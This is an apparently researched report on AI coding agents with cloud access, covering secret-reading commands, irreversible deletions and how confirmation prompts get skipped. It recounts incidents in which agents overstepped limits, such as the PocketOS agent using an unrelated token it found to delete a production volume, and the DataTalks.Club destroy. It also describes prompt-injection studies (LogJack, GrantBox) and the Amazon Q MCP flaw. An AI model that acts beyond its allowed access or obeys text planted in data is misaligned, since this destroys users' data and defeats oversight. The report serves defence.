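Contributor is the role most likely to cause trouble for agents, because it is a natural choice for a principal that has to manage resources. Its holder can list a storage account's keys and use them to read the stored data, unless the customer has restricted this in some other way. An administrator might not expect this, because the role itself contains no permissions for reading stored data, as *Access Keys*, from the security company Tenable, points out. Tenable believes that many practitioners don't know about this access, though that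 is an impression from its own work, not a measurement.

Microsoft says the Virtual Machine Contributor role lets its holder manage virtual machines but not the storage account connected to them. But the same table lists permission to view and regenerate that account's keys. Regenerating a key disables the old one, so any program that still uses it loses access.

An agent with the Reader role can do most listing work in Azure but cannot get storage keys. If it has the Contributor role instead, the user has to rely on the agent to avoid commands that list those keys, or on a command guard to block them.

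Microsoft's *az cosmosdb keys* documents a similar `list` command for Cosmos DB, Azure's distributed database, that returns access keys or connection strings. One option returns read-only keys, which are less dangerous because the holder can't alter the data, though the holder can still read it.

### How harmless commands add up

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a web app can't open its stored files. The agent runs `az account show` to confirm that it is in the right subscription, then lists the storage accounts and finds the one the app uses. To test whether that account works, it lists the account's keys and connects with one of them. Each step is a reasonable way to investigate the fault, and none changes anything. But the transcript now contains a key to all of the app's files, and the output of the first two commands shows which subscription and account the key belongs to.

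An attacker could learn the same things in the same order. Someone who has stolen an AWS key may not know whose it is or whether it still works, and an identity check reveals both. The name in the ARN may also hint at the principal's permissions, since `backup-admin` suggests broader access than `test-user`. Listing commands then show which machines, databases and storage buckets the key can reach, and rejected commands show what it isn't permitted to do. The demonstration of a flaw in Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant, ran an identity check, which is enough to show whose credential a command has used.

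Developers and agents run identity checks for good reasons, so a check is not in itself a sign of an attack. It also gives a thief no access that the key didn't already give. Blocking the check on a developer's computer would remove a useful safeguard and do little to stop a thief, who can run it somewhere else. Limiting what the principal can reach makes more sense, because a thief who confirms that a key works can then do little with it.

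### Output that contains instructions

The three questions don't cover how a command's output can affect the agent. Prompt injection occurs when the agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction.

A listing command that is harmless to the account can lead an agent to run a harmful one. For example, anyone with permission to edit a machine's label can put an instruction in it, which the agent will read when it lists the machines. If the agent follows the instruction, it acts with the developer's permissions, which may include deletion even if the person who wrote the instruction can't delete anything.

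The risk depends on who can write text that appears in the output. Outsiders have little influence over the output of an identity check, which is mostly numbers and names chosen by the customer's own staff. Resource labels are riskier if many people can edit them. Logs are riskier still, because a web server may record text that a stranger sent. LogJack, a study of prompt injection through cloud logs, examines this case. Reading a log easily passes the first of the three questions and often the second, so a user who relied on those questions alone would miss the danger.

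Having a person approve the listing command doesn't remove this danger, because they must decide before there is any output to check. Approval is more useful at the next step, when the agent proposes to act on what it has read.

### The cost of approving every read

Having a person approve every command, including reads, would take a lot of their time on a long task. If an agent needs 40 reads to find out why a website is slow, and a person takes ten seconds to look at each one, the approvals take nearly seven minutes, spread over a period in which the person can't concentrate on anything else. An agent that checks several accounts or regions could need hundreds of approvals.

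The interruptions may also make people less careful about what they approve. Someone who has accepted 39 harmless commands may not read the fortieth closely, and `az storage account keys list` looks a lot like the listing commands before it. It is unclear how strong this effect is for cloud commands. Users might also tell the agent to skip its identity checks to avoid the prompts, which would remove a protection against using the wrong account.

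Some read operations still warrant approval. The Azure MCP Server asks the user for confirmation before running a tool that handles secrets, but not before every read. Users can turn this confirmation off, though Microsoft advises against it and says they should never do so in production or with untrusted input. The server also has a read-only mode that blocks write operations, but this is no substitute for the confirmation because it doesn't prevent an agent from reading a password.

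The same division works for shell commands. An agent can run identity checks freely, and it can usually run listing commands freely too, as long as its principal has modest permissions. Reads that return secrets should require a separate decision each time, or the agent should use a principal that isn't allowed to make them. Settings that might contain a password fall in between. If the team keeps its passwords in a secret manager and out of ordinary settings, the agent can read those settings without a prompt. Otherwise, the user has to check what a setting contains before letting the agent print it.

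## Commands that change or delete resources, and accidents with them

Commands that create, alter or delete a resource or permission change the account, unlike those that only read a setting or password. A mistake in one takes effect as soon as the provider carries out the request. The harm depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the mistake, and commands that look alike differ greatly in how reversible they are.

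### From a stopped machine to a new administrator

| Kind of change | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible setting | `aws ec2 stop-instances` | `gcloud compute instances stop` | `az vm deallocate` | start the machine again |
| New resource | `aws ec2 run-instances` | `gcloud compute instances create` | `az vm create` | delete it, but the charges so far remain |
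| Deletion | `aws ec2 terminate-instances` | `gcloud compute instances delete` | `az vm delete` | restore a backup, if one exists |
| Wider permission | `aws iam attach-user-policy` | `gcloud projects add-iam-policy-binding` | `az role assignment create` | remove the permission, but its effects may remain |

Stopping a virtual machine is usually easy to reverse. AWS's *terminate-instances*, the manual page for deleting virtual machines, explains that a stopped machine keeps its attached disks, so its owner can start it again. But if a website runs on only one machine, customers can't use it while that machine is off. Changes to settings can be reversed only if somebody knows the old values. If an agent overwrites an app's configuration without printing it first, the agent's user may have to work out what those values were.

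Creating a resource doesn't damage existing ones, but the customer usually pays for it until someone deletes it. A machine that an agent starts for a five-minute test can run for months if nobody checks the bill. A mistake while deleting it can also cost far more than the machine did.

Deleting a machine on AWS is irreversible. By default, AWS also deletes the disks attached to it at launch, and one command can name up to 1,000 machines. If one of the machine IDs is wrong, AWS deletes none of the machines. If one machine has termination protection, a setting that blocks deletion, AWS reports a failure and keeps all the listed machines in the same zone (one of the separate sites that make up a region). But it still deletes the others if they are in zones where no listed machine is protected. An agent that took the failure message at face value would tell its user that all the machines still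 existed. A quick look at a list of machines might not reveal the mistake, because deleted machines stay visible for about an hour.

A permission change alters no data itself, but it can let later commands do harm. Suppose AWS denies an agent's attempt to read a storage bucket, and the agent's principal is allowed to edit permissions. The agent gives that principal administrator rights, reads the bucket and finishes its task. Any later command run under the same principal, including one from another program, can now delete almost anything in the account. An administrator can usually reverse the permission change with one command, but that doesn't restore what was deleted.

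The command `aws rds modify-db-instance` can switch off deletion protection for a database in AWS's managed Relational Database Service (RDS). AWS notes that this causes no outage. A person who approves an agent's commands one at a time would see a harmless, reversible change, but it removes the main obstacle to deleting the database.

### Prompts and previews

All three providers offer some protection against mistaken deletions, but their command-line tools put it in different places.

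| | `aws` | `gcloud` | `az` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before deleting a virtual machine? | no | yes | yes |
| Option that skips the question once | not needed | `--quiet` | `--yes` |
| Setting that skips it every time | not needed | `disable_prompts` | `disable_confirm_prompt` |
| Preview | `--dry-run` on some commands, which only tests permission | no general option | `--what-if`, which shows the planned changes |

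`aws ec2 terminate-instances` has no option that asks for confirmation. The AWS CLI's auto-prompt feature suggests parameters as a person types, but doesn't ask whether to go ahead. According to AWS, a person deleting a database on its website has to type "delete me" in a box. An agent using the CLI only has to give the database's name and choose whether to save a final snapshot, which is a copy of the data.

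The `--dry-run` option only tests whether the principal has permission to delete the machine, without deleting it. The test therefore succeeds even if an agent is about to delete a production machine with a production credential.

`gcloud` asks for confirmation before some operations. Google Cloud describes these prompts as undesirable in most scripts and explains how to turn them off, for one command or for all of them. With prompts off, `gcloud` uses the default answer to each question, or reports an error if there is none. In output that user3480774 posted on a programming forum about ten years ago, the question about deleting three machines ended in "(Y/n)", where the capital letter marks yes as the default. If yes is still the default, `gcloud` will go ahead with such a deletion without asking when prompts are off.

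`az` works in much the same way. Microsoft documents how to turn off its confirmation prompts in the configuration file or with an environment variable, but elsewhere advises against making yes the answer to every prompt. Azure has the most informative preview of the three. Microsoft listed a `--what-if` option among the new features of `az` in November 2025 and presents it as a way to see what a command will do before running it.

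Azure has a similar preview for deployments, in which a user describes a set of resources in a file and Azure creates or changes them together. Microsoft warns that in rare cases the preview leaves out every resource in one part of the file. Versions of `az` from 2.75.0 onwards report the omission, but earlier versions don't, so an agent using one could mistake a partial list of changes for a complete one.

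### Deletion protection and recovery

Unlike prompts and previews, which are part of the tool on the user's computer, deletion protection is set on the resource, so it also blocks deletions from a Python script, Terraform or the web console. AWS won't delete an RDS database while protection is on. Protection is on by default for databases created in the console, but may be off for those created another way. Azure's resource locks and AWS's explicit denials can also block deletions.

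To recover from a deletion, the customer needs a copy of the data that the same request didn't remove. RDS makes automated backups, but AWS states that by default it removes them immediately after deleting the database. The customer can choose to keep them or to save a final snapshot. Otherwise, the customer has to rely on AWS's support staff, who AWS says may be able to recover the database up to six days after the deletion request. Google Cloud and Azure also keep some deleted resources for a time, under rules that vary by service.

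### Why a prompt may not stop an agent

A confirmation prompt gives a person a chance to notice a mistake before the command runs. Nobody is at the keyboard when a script runs the command, so the script's author normally turns the prompt off in advance. Published scripts often do this with options such as `--quiet` and `--yes`, and a model trained on them may routinely add one to a deletion. Prompts can also be turned off in saved settings, which are easier to overlook. If a developer turned off all prompts this way last year to make a script work, they are also off for the agent she starts today.

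Error messages can lead to the same result. Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, says that when its older tool produced a warning and no user was there to respond, the tool stopped with an error that included the option for running without confirmation. Agents read the error and added the option. Prisma has an interest here because it is promoting a newer design, but the same thing could plausibly happen with any tool whose error messages show how to override it.

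If a confirmation prompt does appear and the agent answers it, the same model that wrote the command is checking it with the same information. If it has mistaken a production database for a duplicate, "Do you want to continue?" gives it no reason to reconsider. A person who confirms their own command has a similar weakness, but may remember something about the database that isn't on the screen. The prompt is more useful if it names the target and goes to someone who can check that target independently.

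### The Cost Explorer interruption

The best-known dispute about such an accident concerns AWS itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. *Amazon's cloud was hit by two outages involving AI tools in December* (2026), a Reuters story published by DZRH News, summarises the main one. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and customers could not use a system for 13 hours. The Financial Times' sources said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

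Deleting and recreating a test system is a common way to repair it, since the interruption doesn't matter there. Doing the same to a live system leaves customers without service until the replacement works. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* adds that the Financial Times had four sources, and that a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

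Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. In other statements it placed that region in mainland China. It also said no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation before acting, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that AI tools were involved only by coincidence. The Decoder also quotes Amazon's claim that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

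The two accounts conflict less than either side suggests. A role with too many permissions explains how someone could delete the environment, and an agent's choice could explain why it happened. Amazon disputed the cause in its published reply but didn't describe what Kiro did. Neither side has said which commands ran, so it's unclear whether the agent used `aws`.

Amazon's point about manual action is correct, but it doesn't show whether agents make such mistakes more often than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but gave no figures. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for production access, which would help whether a person or a model wrote the change.

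The second incident is even less clear. Amazon said the claim that the incident affected AWS was entirely false, but also said that the incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### The DataTalks.Club loss

There is much better evidence about an accident at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, recounts it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent used both the AWS CLI and Terraform, and it deleted his production systems with Terraform.

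Terraform plans changes by comparing the user's written description with a state file, which is its record of the resources it has created. `terraform destroy` deletes everything in that record. The command doesn't have to name any resources, so what it deletes depends on which state file is in the folder.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. He added it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform so that the two could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it.

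Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With no record of existing resources, Terraform planned to create the whole infrastructure again. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said that the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. By the time he realized this, Claude Code was already carrying out the plan, because he had turned off its permission prompts. He stopped Claude Code, but it had already created some duplicate resources.

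Grigorev then asked the agent to find the duplicates with the AWS CLI and delete only those. He told Rootly that he had also ordered the agent to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While the agent worked, he copied his old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to the archive.

The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one by one, it proposed `terraform destroy` as the cleaner method. That would have been reasonable with the new state file, which covered only what Terraform had just created. Because the old file was in the folder, the command deleted the production database, the private network, the load balancers (which share incoming traffic between servers) and the rest of the course platform. Grigorev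 writes in his post that he didn't stop the command, but says in the interview that he agreed to it.

He wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 am, but the backups had disappeared along with the database. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. They restored it about a day after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

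The loss happened after a missing file was restored, when an agent and its user had different ideas of what the folder contained. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake began the trouble, but the missing file led only to duplicates.

### The Azure tasks in TheMCPCompany

Published accidents don't show how often agents go wrong, because people choose which ones to publish. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a fixed set of tasks in a real Azure subscription. The agents used an MCP server rather than relying on `az`. The researchers built the server from Azure's API, with 16,837 tools, roughly one for each kind of request, and gave the agents a search function to find the tools they needed.

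Ten simple tasks each required a specific action on a specific resource, such as adding a label or deleting a machine. Seven harder tasks gave the agent a goal, such as repairing a broken web app. A separate program checked the results and gave no credit for partial success.

Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each completed nine of the ten simple tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed six, GPT-4.1 five and GPT-5-mini two. No model completed more than one of the seven harder tasks. GPT-4.1 and o3 were clearly told to use the MCP tools, but they often tried command-line tools instead and gave up when that failed.

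All six models date from April to August 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Seventeen tasks are also too few to compare the models closely. The descriptions of how the agents failed are more useful because they show what happens when an agent keeps making changes without knowing what is wrong.

In one task, a web app wouldn't load because its database was set to the wrong version of an interface. GPT-5 didn't find the tool for reading the app's logs. It assumed the problem was permissions or passwords, although its reasoning showed it had no firm evidence for this, and it kept changing secrets and settings until it ran out of budget. Opus 4.1 identified an incompatibility with the database, but it changed the app's settings instead of the database's and left the app broken.

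In another task, the agent had to switch a web app from using a key to using a role to access its database. Both models disabled key access and deleted the stored secrets, but neither updated the app's code, so the app stopped working. Each change was a legitimate part of the task. GPT-5 noted in its summary that the code still needed updating.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also report that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during the Azure tasks. They mention this as an example of the risks and don't describe what led to it. Their scoring measured whether an agent completed the job, not what else it damaged, so this one deletion doesn't show how often such accidents happen.

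### Wrong beliefs, wide permissions and missing backups

An agent's misunderstanding of the account contributed more to some of these accidents than to others, and at DataTalks.Club it was decisive. An identity check wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the duplicates and the production systems were in the same AWS account and the agent was using the right credential. Printing the contents of the state file just before the destroy command would have exposed it, if somebody had read the list. Grigorev knows what happens when a production state file is in the folder and believes he wouldn't have made the mistake by hand, but he had delegated the step that created the danger. He still holds himself responsible, not Claude.

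Prisma cites another mix-up between environments, in which a request to add one field to a database ended with the loss of 87 tables. The project's settings pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check for this.

An agent acting on a wrong belief can do only as much damage as the principal's permissions allow. Removing a few duplicates from a new website didn't require permission to delete another site's database, but the shared Terraform project and credential allowed it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* makes the same criticism. In the Cost Explorer case, excessive permissions are the only cause Amazon accepts, and outsiders know little about what the agent had concluded. Narrower permissions can't remove all the risk, because an engineer who repairs production systems needs to be able to change them.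 Review by a second person covers some of the remaining risk.

Grigorev still kept all his projects in a single AWS account after the loss, because he works alone and considers separate accounts too much overhead. But he split the new website into its own Terraform project, turned on deletion protection and stopped letting agents run Terraform. For larger teams, he recommends separating accounts so that an agent working on a test system cannot reach production.

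Careful checks and narrow permissions can't restore a database that has been deleted by mistake. In the Azure tests, the researchers could rebuild each task's environment from a Terraform script, so losing a machine did little harm. A script can also recreate an empty database, but it can't recover data such as the two and a half years of homework in Grigorev's. He now keeps backups in separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night a program also builds a new database from the latest automated backup and runs a query on it to check that the backup can be restored.

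## How an agent's cloud access gets misused

Misuse means using a credential for something its owner did not authorise, such as deleting a database with a key the owner created for another purpose. Grigorev's case was an accident rather than misuse. He had asked his agent to delete resources and let it use a credential for that job, but it deleted the wrong ones.

Whether a request was misuse depends on what the owner had agreed to, and there may be no written record of that. The provider's IAM check only establishes whether a principal has permission, and a misused credential usually passes it because the credential is genuine.

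*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymised case that falls just outside the definition. Three developers on one team had turned off approval prompts for their coding agents, on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. A review found that the developers had created the tables shortly before as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised and did no harm. But nothing independent of the agents would have stopped an unwanted deletion.

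An agent's access can lead to misuse by three routes, and each depends on a different fact about the agent's surroundings.

| Route | What happens | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Found credential | The agent uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task | The agent can read credentials stored on the computer |
| Misleading data | The agent follows instructions that somebody placed in data | Untrusted text enters the agent's input |
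| Neighbouring software | Another program on the computer uses the developer's credential | The program inherits the developer's environment |

Thieves can also use their own agents. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intrusion observed by Sysdig, a security company. The victim had left AWS keys in a public storage bucket, and the attacker used them to gain administrator rights in under ten minutes. Sysdig inferred that language models had helped, partly because the attacker tried account numbers that didn't exist. The victim's own agents weren't involved, and keeping the bucket private would have protected the keys.

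### The token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. An agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Most of what outsiders know about the agent's actions comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

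The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the production volume, along with the backups stored there. Crane says this took nine seconds.

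When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model generates such an answer afterwards from the text in its context, so the answer is a plausible reconstruction, not a record of what caused the deletion.

Crane's account mentions no attacker or planted instruction. The agent could use the token because it could read the file. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but this rule was only text in the model's input. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the incident for insurers, gives it a control score of C0 because no technical boundary kept the agent away from production.

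The provider was Railway, a hosting company, not AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. The agent sent its request to Railway's API with `curl`, a general program for web requests, rather than with any of those three providers' command-line tools. Some later accounts misidentify the credential. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says that the agent found an AWS key, but Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), identifies it as a Railway API token. The same thing could happen with a cloud key in a readable file, but the incident is not evidence about the permission systems of the three large providers.

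Crane and Railway disagree about the token's permissions. Crane says every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. According to Railway's *Public API*, a customer can limit a token to one workspace or to one environment within a project. A token limited to staging should have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume. But these limits don't restrict which operations a token allows, so if PocketOS needed to change domains in production, a token for that environment might still have allowed the deletion.

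PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), published in August, still describes the backups as unrecoverable.

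Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion through the API was immediate. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window didn't cover API deletions. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May, and began to delay the deletion of backups. An agent that finds a token can still delete a volume, but the customer now has two days to notice and undo it. The delay doesn't prevent other uses of a found token, such as reading private data.

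### How often agents use credentials they find

One incident can't show how often agents do this, and the available measurements are limited. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) planted an administrator's credential in a test environment and ran four small open models on eight kinds of database. No agent used the credential in 288 runs (95% interval 0% to 1.3%), but no agent saw it either, and only three runs queried the configuration that could have led to it. In 127 runs, the agent did try some other identity. The test is therefore weak evidence of what these models would do if they saw an administrator's credential, and weaker evidence of what the larger models that developers use for coding would do.

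There is better evidence that stored credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 53% of which relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. It also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them valid. An agent on a developer's computer can also read private files, so it may have access to more credentials than such surveys count.

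### LogJack: instructions in cloud logs

An agent can also misuse a credential that its user gave it for the task if it follows a prompt injection in data from the cloud account. An attacker can plant the injection without access to the account, because logs can include text that strangers send to a website.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether an agent investigating AWS faults would follow commands planted in the text it read. Shah stored 42 log entries, error reports and build records in real AWS services. Of these, 32 contained a planted command and 10 were harmless controls. Some planted commands had an obvious marker, while others looked like repair advice from a company's engineers. Their aims included widening permissions, stealing data and running an attacker's program on the agent's computer. The agent could request any `aws` or shell command, but the test software intercepted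 each request without running it.

Shah ran every text five times on each of eight models, giving 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per model in each of three conditions. In the "active" condition, the instructions allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" condition added an order to report findings and not execute any fixes. In the third condition, the instructions were to carry out fixes directly. Shah counted a hijack when the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

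| Model | Hijacked, active (95% interval) | Hijacked, passive (95% interval) | Any dangerous command, active | Dangerous command on harmless controls, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 30.0% (23.0–37.7) | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 1.9% (0.4–5.4) | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 0% (0–2.3) | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 0.6% (0–3.4) | 41.2% | 0% |
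| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 0% (0–2.3) | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 0% (0–2.3) | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 0.6% (0–3.4) | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% (0–2.3) | 0% (0–2.3) | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column gives the false positives. Claude Opus 4.6 requested a dangerous command about as often on harmless control texts (9 of 50 trials) as on attack texts (25 of 160), so its overall rate of dangerous commands is not evidence that the attacks influenced it. However, it copied a planted command in 8.8% of attack trials, which is evidence of influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it requested other dangerous commands in 31 attack trials and in none of the control trials, which suggests that the planted text affected it less directly.

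Some of the harmless controls were reports of faults that engineers had already fixed, and these reports included the commands the engineers had used. Llama requested dangerous commands in 44% of control trials, so it would be a poor choice for this job even if nobody attacked it.

The added instruction not to execute fixes brought the rate of following the planted command to 2% or less for seven of the eight models and ended the false positives for all eight. Llama still followed the command in nearly a third of trials. The instruction also rules out the repairs that many people want such an agent to make.

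Noticing an attack didn't always stop a model from acting on it. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 80% of active trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, but both sometimes still requested dangerous commands afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a suspicious command, removed the web address the command would have sent data to, and then requested the rest of it, which would have changed a production setting. Devstral justified one command by pointing out that the solution was documented in the log. GPT-4o rejected an obvious attack in all five trials but followed a disguised one in all five.

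Six of the planted texts were meant to get an outsider's code running on the agent's computer. In the active condition, Llama and Gemini each complied in 29 of 30 trials, and GPT-4o complied in 22. Neither Claude model complied under any of the three sets of instructions.

Shah also ran the texts through filters meant to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 and Google's Model Armor caught none, though both detected the same commands without the log formatting. AWS's filter doesn't inspect tool results. The timestamps and error messages around the planted text apparently made it look like ordinary operations work, which is also why the models followed it.

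The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the 160 trials were independent. Each text appears five times, and GPT-4o's results suggest that a model tends to respond to the same text in the same way. If all five trials of a text always agreed, we would effectively have only 32 observations, and GPT-4o's interval would run from roughly 35% to 70%. The large gap between Llama and the Claude models would remain, but the order of the models in the middle might change.

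Shah wrote the texts by hand and identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, without checking how accurate the patterns were. The trials ran on 9 and 10 April 2026, when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were already more than a year old, so their rates are weak evidence of how newer models would behave.

### GrantBox: attacks through MCP tools

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same weakness in agents that use MCP servers. Its test system, GrantBox, connects an agent to 10 servers with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, email, files and other services. A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 hijacking cases. Each hijacking case was a harmful request with a plausible reason attached, which GrantBox inserted into outside content that the agent read while working.

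The researchers combined each ordinary request with five randomly chosen hijacking cases, giving 500 runs per model in each of two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chooses its next tool after seeing the last result. In Plan-and-Execute mode, it writes a complete plan before it starts.

| Model | Attack success, ReAct | Attack success, Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
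| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning in advance helped three of the four models resist attacks, presumably because the planted request didn't fit the plan. Attacks still succeeded in 71% of runs against GPT-5, the most resistant model when planning in advance. Attacks aimed at disrupting infrastructure succeeded in 82% to 91% of ReAct runs, depending on the model. The models asked for confirmation more often when an action looked irreversible, but not often enough to lower the success rates much.

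Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to hijack because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish this. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest rate in one mode and the highest in the other. In LogJack, the two Claude models, which are much newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, resisted best.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the 500 runs were independent, the margin of error on GPT-5's 90.2% would be about 2.6 percentage points either way, but they reuse the same 50 cases, so the real uncertainty is larger. The paper also doesn't define a successful attack, which could mean that the agent called the harmful tool or that the tool did the damage. It reports no false positives and tests no defences. Its infrastructure tools use Alibaba Cloud accounts, so the results concern how models respond to planted requests, not how AWS, Google Cloud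 or Azure handle them.

### From a test to a real account

The high rates in both studies are not the probability that an attack on a company would succeed. For planted text to do harm in a real account, several things have to happen in turn:

`P(harm) = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent follows it) × P(principal has permission) × P(nothing else stops it)`

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. LogJack and GrantBox supply the text to the agent directly, so they mainly estimate the second probability. LogJack can't estimate the last two because it intercepts commands before IAM or deletion protection could block them. An agent that follows half of the planted commands it reads, as GPT-4o did, still can't give anyone administrator rights if its principal can only read logs and list machines. With an administrator's credential, every probability after the second could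 be close to one.

Real attackers may also do better than the attacks in these tests. Shah's texts were fixed, while an attacker who can trigger an error many times can try many wordings. LogJack ended each conversation at the first dangerous command, so it didn't measure how far a hijacked agent would go.

Real products are at risk as well as test software. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced that crafted instructions could cause its agent Kiro to write to sensitive files and so run an outsider's commands on the developer's computer. Version 0.11 fixed this. Shah also describes a 2025 attack on Amazon Q, in which someone slipped a prompt into its extension for the VS Code editor that told the agent to delete storage buckets, virtual machines and users. That prompt came with the agent's own software rather than from a log, but the attack relied on the same weakness.

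### The Amazon Q extension

In 2026 the same extension turned out to have another flaw, which could be exploited without misleading the model. *MCP Auto-Execution*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, explains that Amazon Q read a list of MCP servers from the project folder and started them without asking the developer. The list gives the command for starting each server, so whoever wrote it could run a command of their choice on the developer's computer.

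The attack needed a developer to download a project containing such a file, open it in VS Code and activate Amazon Q. An attacker could, for example, present the project as a coding test in a fake job interview. Wiz says that no check on whether the developer trusted the folder stopped the command from running. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says that the developer had to trust the folder when prompted. The two accounts differ on whether refusing would have protected the developer, but someone who wants to work on a project has a reason to trust the folder anyway.

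The new program inherited the developer's whole environment, including any AWS keys in environment variables, sign-in tokens for cloud CLIs and access to the developer's SSH keys, which are used to connect to other computers. Agents get their cloud access by inheriting this same environment, so the outsider's program got the same access as an agent.

Wiz had the program run `aws sts get-caller-identity` and captured the result, which showed the developer's active AWS session. This proved that an outsider's program could act as the developer, with the developer's permissions.

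The attack didn't require the model to read the attacker's text or choose a command, so it would have worked even if the model could resist every attack in LogJack. An approval prompt that covered only the commands the model requests wouldn't have stopped it either.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and AWS fixed it on 12 May in version 1.65.0 of the language server, the background program behind the extension. Amazon Q now asks for consent before it starts an MCP server that a project folder specifies. AWS recommends version 1.69.0 or later, which also fixes a related flaw involving links to files outside the project. Most installations update automatically. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers are not known to have used the flaw.

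Similar flaws have appeared in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, another code editor with an agent. Wiz also lists two from 2020 and 2021, before coding agents were common, in VS Code and one of its extensions. The consent prompt lets the developer reject an unfamiliar program. But neither Wiz nor AWS says that an accepted program now receives fewer environment variables, so a developer who approves a server that turns out to be malicious may still give it every credential in the terminal. Wiz generally advises giving such programs only the variables they need.

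## Guards that check the command before it runs

The hijacked models in LogJack did no damage because the test software intercepted every command they requested. On a developer's computer, a command guard intercepts the model's commands, but it has to let useful ones through. It compares the text of each command with a set of rules to decide whether to run, hold or block it.

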